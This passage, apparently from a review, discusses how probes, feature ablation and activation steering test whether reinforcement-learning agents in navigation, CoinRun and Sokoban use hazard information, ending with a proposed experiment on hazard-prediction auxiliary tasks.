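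Some of these collisions were repeated attempts to push through the same obstacle. When Pham and colleagues considered only places where the agent had not yet become stuck, the policy signals scored 0.478 to 0.645, while clearance calculated from a depth image scored 0.714 to 0.851.

Pham and colleagues tested only three summaries of the policy's output: its uncertainty, the gap between its top two choices, and its probability of stopping. These results don't show that the networks lacked information about collisions, and they stress that the hidden features might encode the risk. Training a probe on those features with the same collision labels would test this.

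Their external guard shows that an agent can behave much more safely with no change to its network. With sliding disabled, the guard cut collision steps by 62 to 98 per cent in five agents and raised their success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. However, separate collisions became more frequent in three of the five, because the guard broke one long push against an obstacle into several short contacts. With sliding allowed, it cut collision steps by 58 to 88 per cent in the four agents tested, with no clear change in success.

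The benchmark also shows that the labels used to train a probe can be unreliable. Some navigation software infers a collision when the agent fails to move. When the agent could slide along walls, this rule missed every contact in 78 to 88 per cent of the episodes that contained one, because the agent kept moving. A probe trained on such labels would learn to recognise when the agent is stuck rather than when it touches an obstacle.

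### Removing information to see whether it matters

A probe can find hazard information that the policy never uses, as in the two-feature example from the theory section, where an extra feature left every choice unchanged. Researchers can test for use by altering the features while the agent acts. The simplest way to remove what a linear probe reads is to subtract the part of the features that lies along its weights:

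g′ = g − (w·g / w·w)·w

Suppose the features are g = (3, 4) and the probe predicts hazard from the second number alone, so w = (0, 1). Removing the component along w gives g′ = (3, 0). If the policy's score for driving forward is the first number, it stays at 3, because it never depended on the hazard information. If the score is the first number minus half the second, it rises from 1 to 3, and the agent becomes more likely to drive forward into danger.

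Damage to any part of a network can make an agent drive badly, so the test needs a control. Researchers compare the test result with the effect of removing random features, and check whether the agent keeps unrelated skills.

Dwivedi and colleagues tested whether agents use the information encoded in their memory by disabling selected memory units, fixing them at their average values. In the object-search agent, disabling the ten units most closely linked to seeing the target made its routes much less efficient. Disabling the units linked to reachable space reduced efficiency less and slightly increased success, perhaps because the agent explored more. In an agent that moved to given coordinates, disabling up to 50 of the 512 units, chosen for their close link to reachable space, hardly changed performance.

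That agent may have had information about obstacles that it did not need. But other units might have carried the same information, in which case disabling 50 units would not have removed it. Training a new probe on the altered features would show whether it remained. Dwivedi and colleagues also measured success, efficiency and episode length, but not collisions, so an agent that bumped into more furniture and still arrived could have looked unaffected.

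### Blinding an agent to one hazard

The clearest evidence that an agent uses hazard features comes from CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past traps and enemies to reach a coin. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained an agent rewarded only for collecting the coin. They traced which features in one hidden layer raised or lowered the agent's value estimate, and found some that responded to buzzsaws and others to enemies. They then edited the network's weights by hand to make the agent blind to one type of hazard at a time, and tested each version on 10,000 levels.

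| Version | Levels lost to buzzsaws | Levels lost to enemies moving left | Levels lost to enemies moving right | Other losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

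Blinding the agent to buzzsaws made it lose to them about 34 times as often, while its losses from other causes hardly changed. General damage to the network would not produce such a specific effect, so the agent was using the buzzsaw feature to survive. The coin reward was enough to train the network to recognize buzzsaws, without a hazard-prediction task.

The edit only partly removed the network's ability to detect buzzsaws. It raised losses by about 12 percentage points, while making the buzzsaws invisible raised them by about 32, so the edit had roughly 39 per cent of the effect of invisibility. Hilton and colleagues tried further edits but could not exceed about 50 per cent without harming the agent's other abilities. The network evidently had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, so a removal test that finds no effect is hard to interpret.

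A hazard feature can also affect the value estimate without affecting behaviour. In one case, the estimated chance of finishing the level fell from 94 to 85 per cent, mainly because the network responded to the agent's crouching figure as though it were a buzzsaw. The drop lasted a single step, which was too brief to change what the agent did.

These features depended on varied training. When Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on only 100 levels, it completed almost all of them but only 62 to 64 per cent of new levels. The features behind its value estimate responded to irrelevant background objects, and the agent seemed to have memorised how long each level would take. A hazard head trained on so few levels could probably also learn its labels by recognising the scenery before each trap. It would then forecast accurately in familiar levels without representing the trap itself.

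### Adding information to steer an agent

Researchers can also insert information and see whether the agent responds to it. Bush, Chung and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent had no explicit model of the game and no auxiliary task.

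Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for every square of the board, whether the agent would step onto it later in the episode, and from which direction. A second set predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and in which direction. Like the steps-to-cost label, these labels depend on what the agent goes on to do. Because "never" is by far the most common answer, they scored the probes by macro F1 instead of plain accuracy. Macro F1 scores each possible answer separately, counting both missed cases and false alarms, and averages the scores, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. The probes did far better than similar ones that read the raw board.

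Bush and colleagues then used the probe's weights to try to change the agent's plan. They designed puzzles with a short and a long solution. As the agent played, they added the weights for "never" to the features of squares on the short route, and the weights for the correct direction to those of squares at the start of the long route. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

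| Change to the agent's features | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect the agent, probe's weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Redirect the agent, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Redirect a box, probe's weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Redirect a box, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The agent usually followed the inserted plan, so its later computations must respond to these features much as the probes do. But random vectors also worked about 30 per cent of the time in five of the six comparisons, which makes the weakest result, 56.2 per cent, far less convincing than it would be without that control.

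The method would suit a car trained to predict hazards. Researchers could add the probe's weights for "collision ahead" to the network's activations while the road is clear, then subtract them as the car approaches an obstacle. If the car brakes in the first case and fails to brake in the second, and random vectors have neither effect, the policy is using the hazard information. If the car's behaviour doesn't change, the policy may be ignoring that information, or the probe may have found only one of several copies of it.

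### The missing comparison

*Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain* comes closest to comparing agents trained with and without hazard prediction. Fang and Stachenfeld trained three versions of an agent to find a hidden reward in a small grid, using 45 random seeds for each. The first version had no auxiliary task, the second had a loss that pushed the features of randomly chosen observations apart, and the third had that loss and also learned to predict its own next features.

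Without an auxiliary task, more of the encoder's output units never activated, and the features of different positions remained more alike. The loss that pushed features apart spaced the positions evenly, regardless of the grid's layout. The features reflected which positions were neighbours only when the agent also learned to predict. The version with the loss but no prediction was needed to separate the effect of prediction from that of pushing features apart.

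The change did not always help. Fang and Stachenfeld froze the trained encoders and then moved the reward, and agents that had learned to predict further ahead adapted faster. But when they left the reward in place and scrambled the connections between positions, the predicting agents did worse than those trained only to keep features apart. These agents did not predict hazards, but an encoder shaped by hazards in one building might likewise hinder an agent in another building where danger follows different patterns.

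Probing only fully trained networks could miss differences in when they learned to encode hazards. *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that auxiliary tasks seem to encourage representations to develop relatively early in training. If hazard prediction has the same effect, two fully trained encoders could contain the same information even though one acquired it much sooner and its agent had fewer accidents during training.

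A direct test would train three versions of one agent, each with many random seeds. The first would have a hazard head whose gradient reaches the encoder, the second would have the same head behind a stop-gradient, and the third would predict an equally common harmless event. None would pass its forecast to the policy, and all would have the same reward and cost limit. Researchers would save each encoder at several points in training and probe all of them on the same recorded episodes, from rooms not used in training. If the probe score were higher for the first version than for the other two, this would show that hazard prediction had changed the representation. Researchers would then remove the hazard information from each encoder, use a new probe to confirm that it was gone, and count crashes and completed trips. If the first version had crashed least before the removal and lost that advantage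 afterwards, the added information would explain its safer behaviour.
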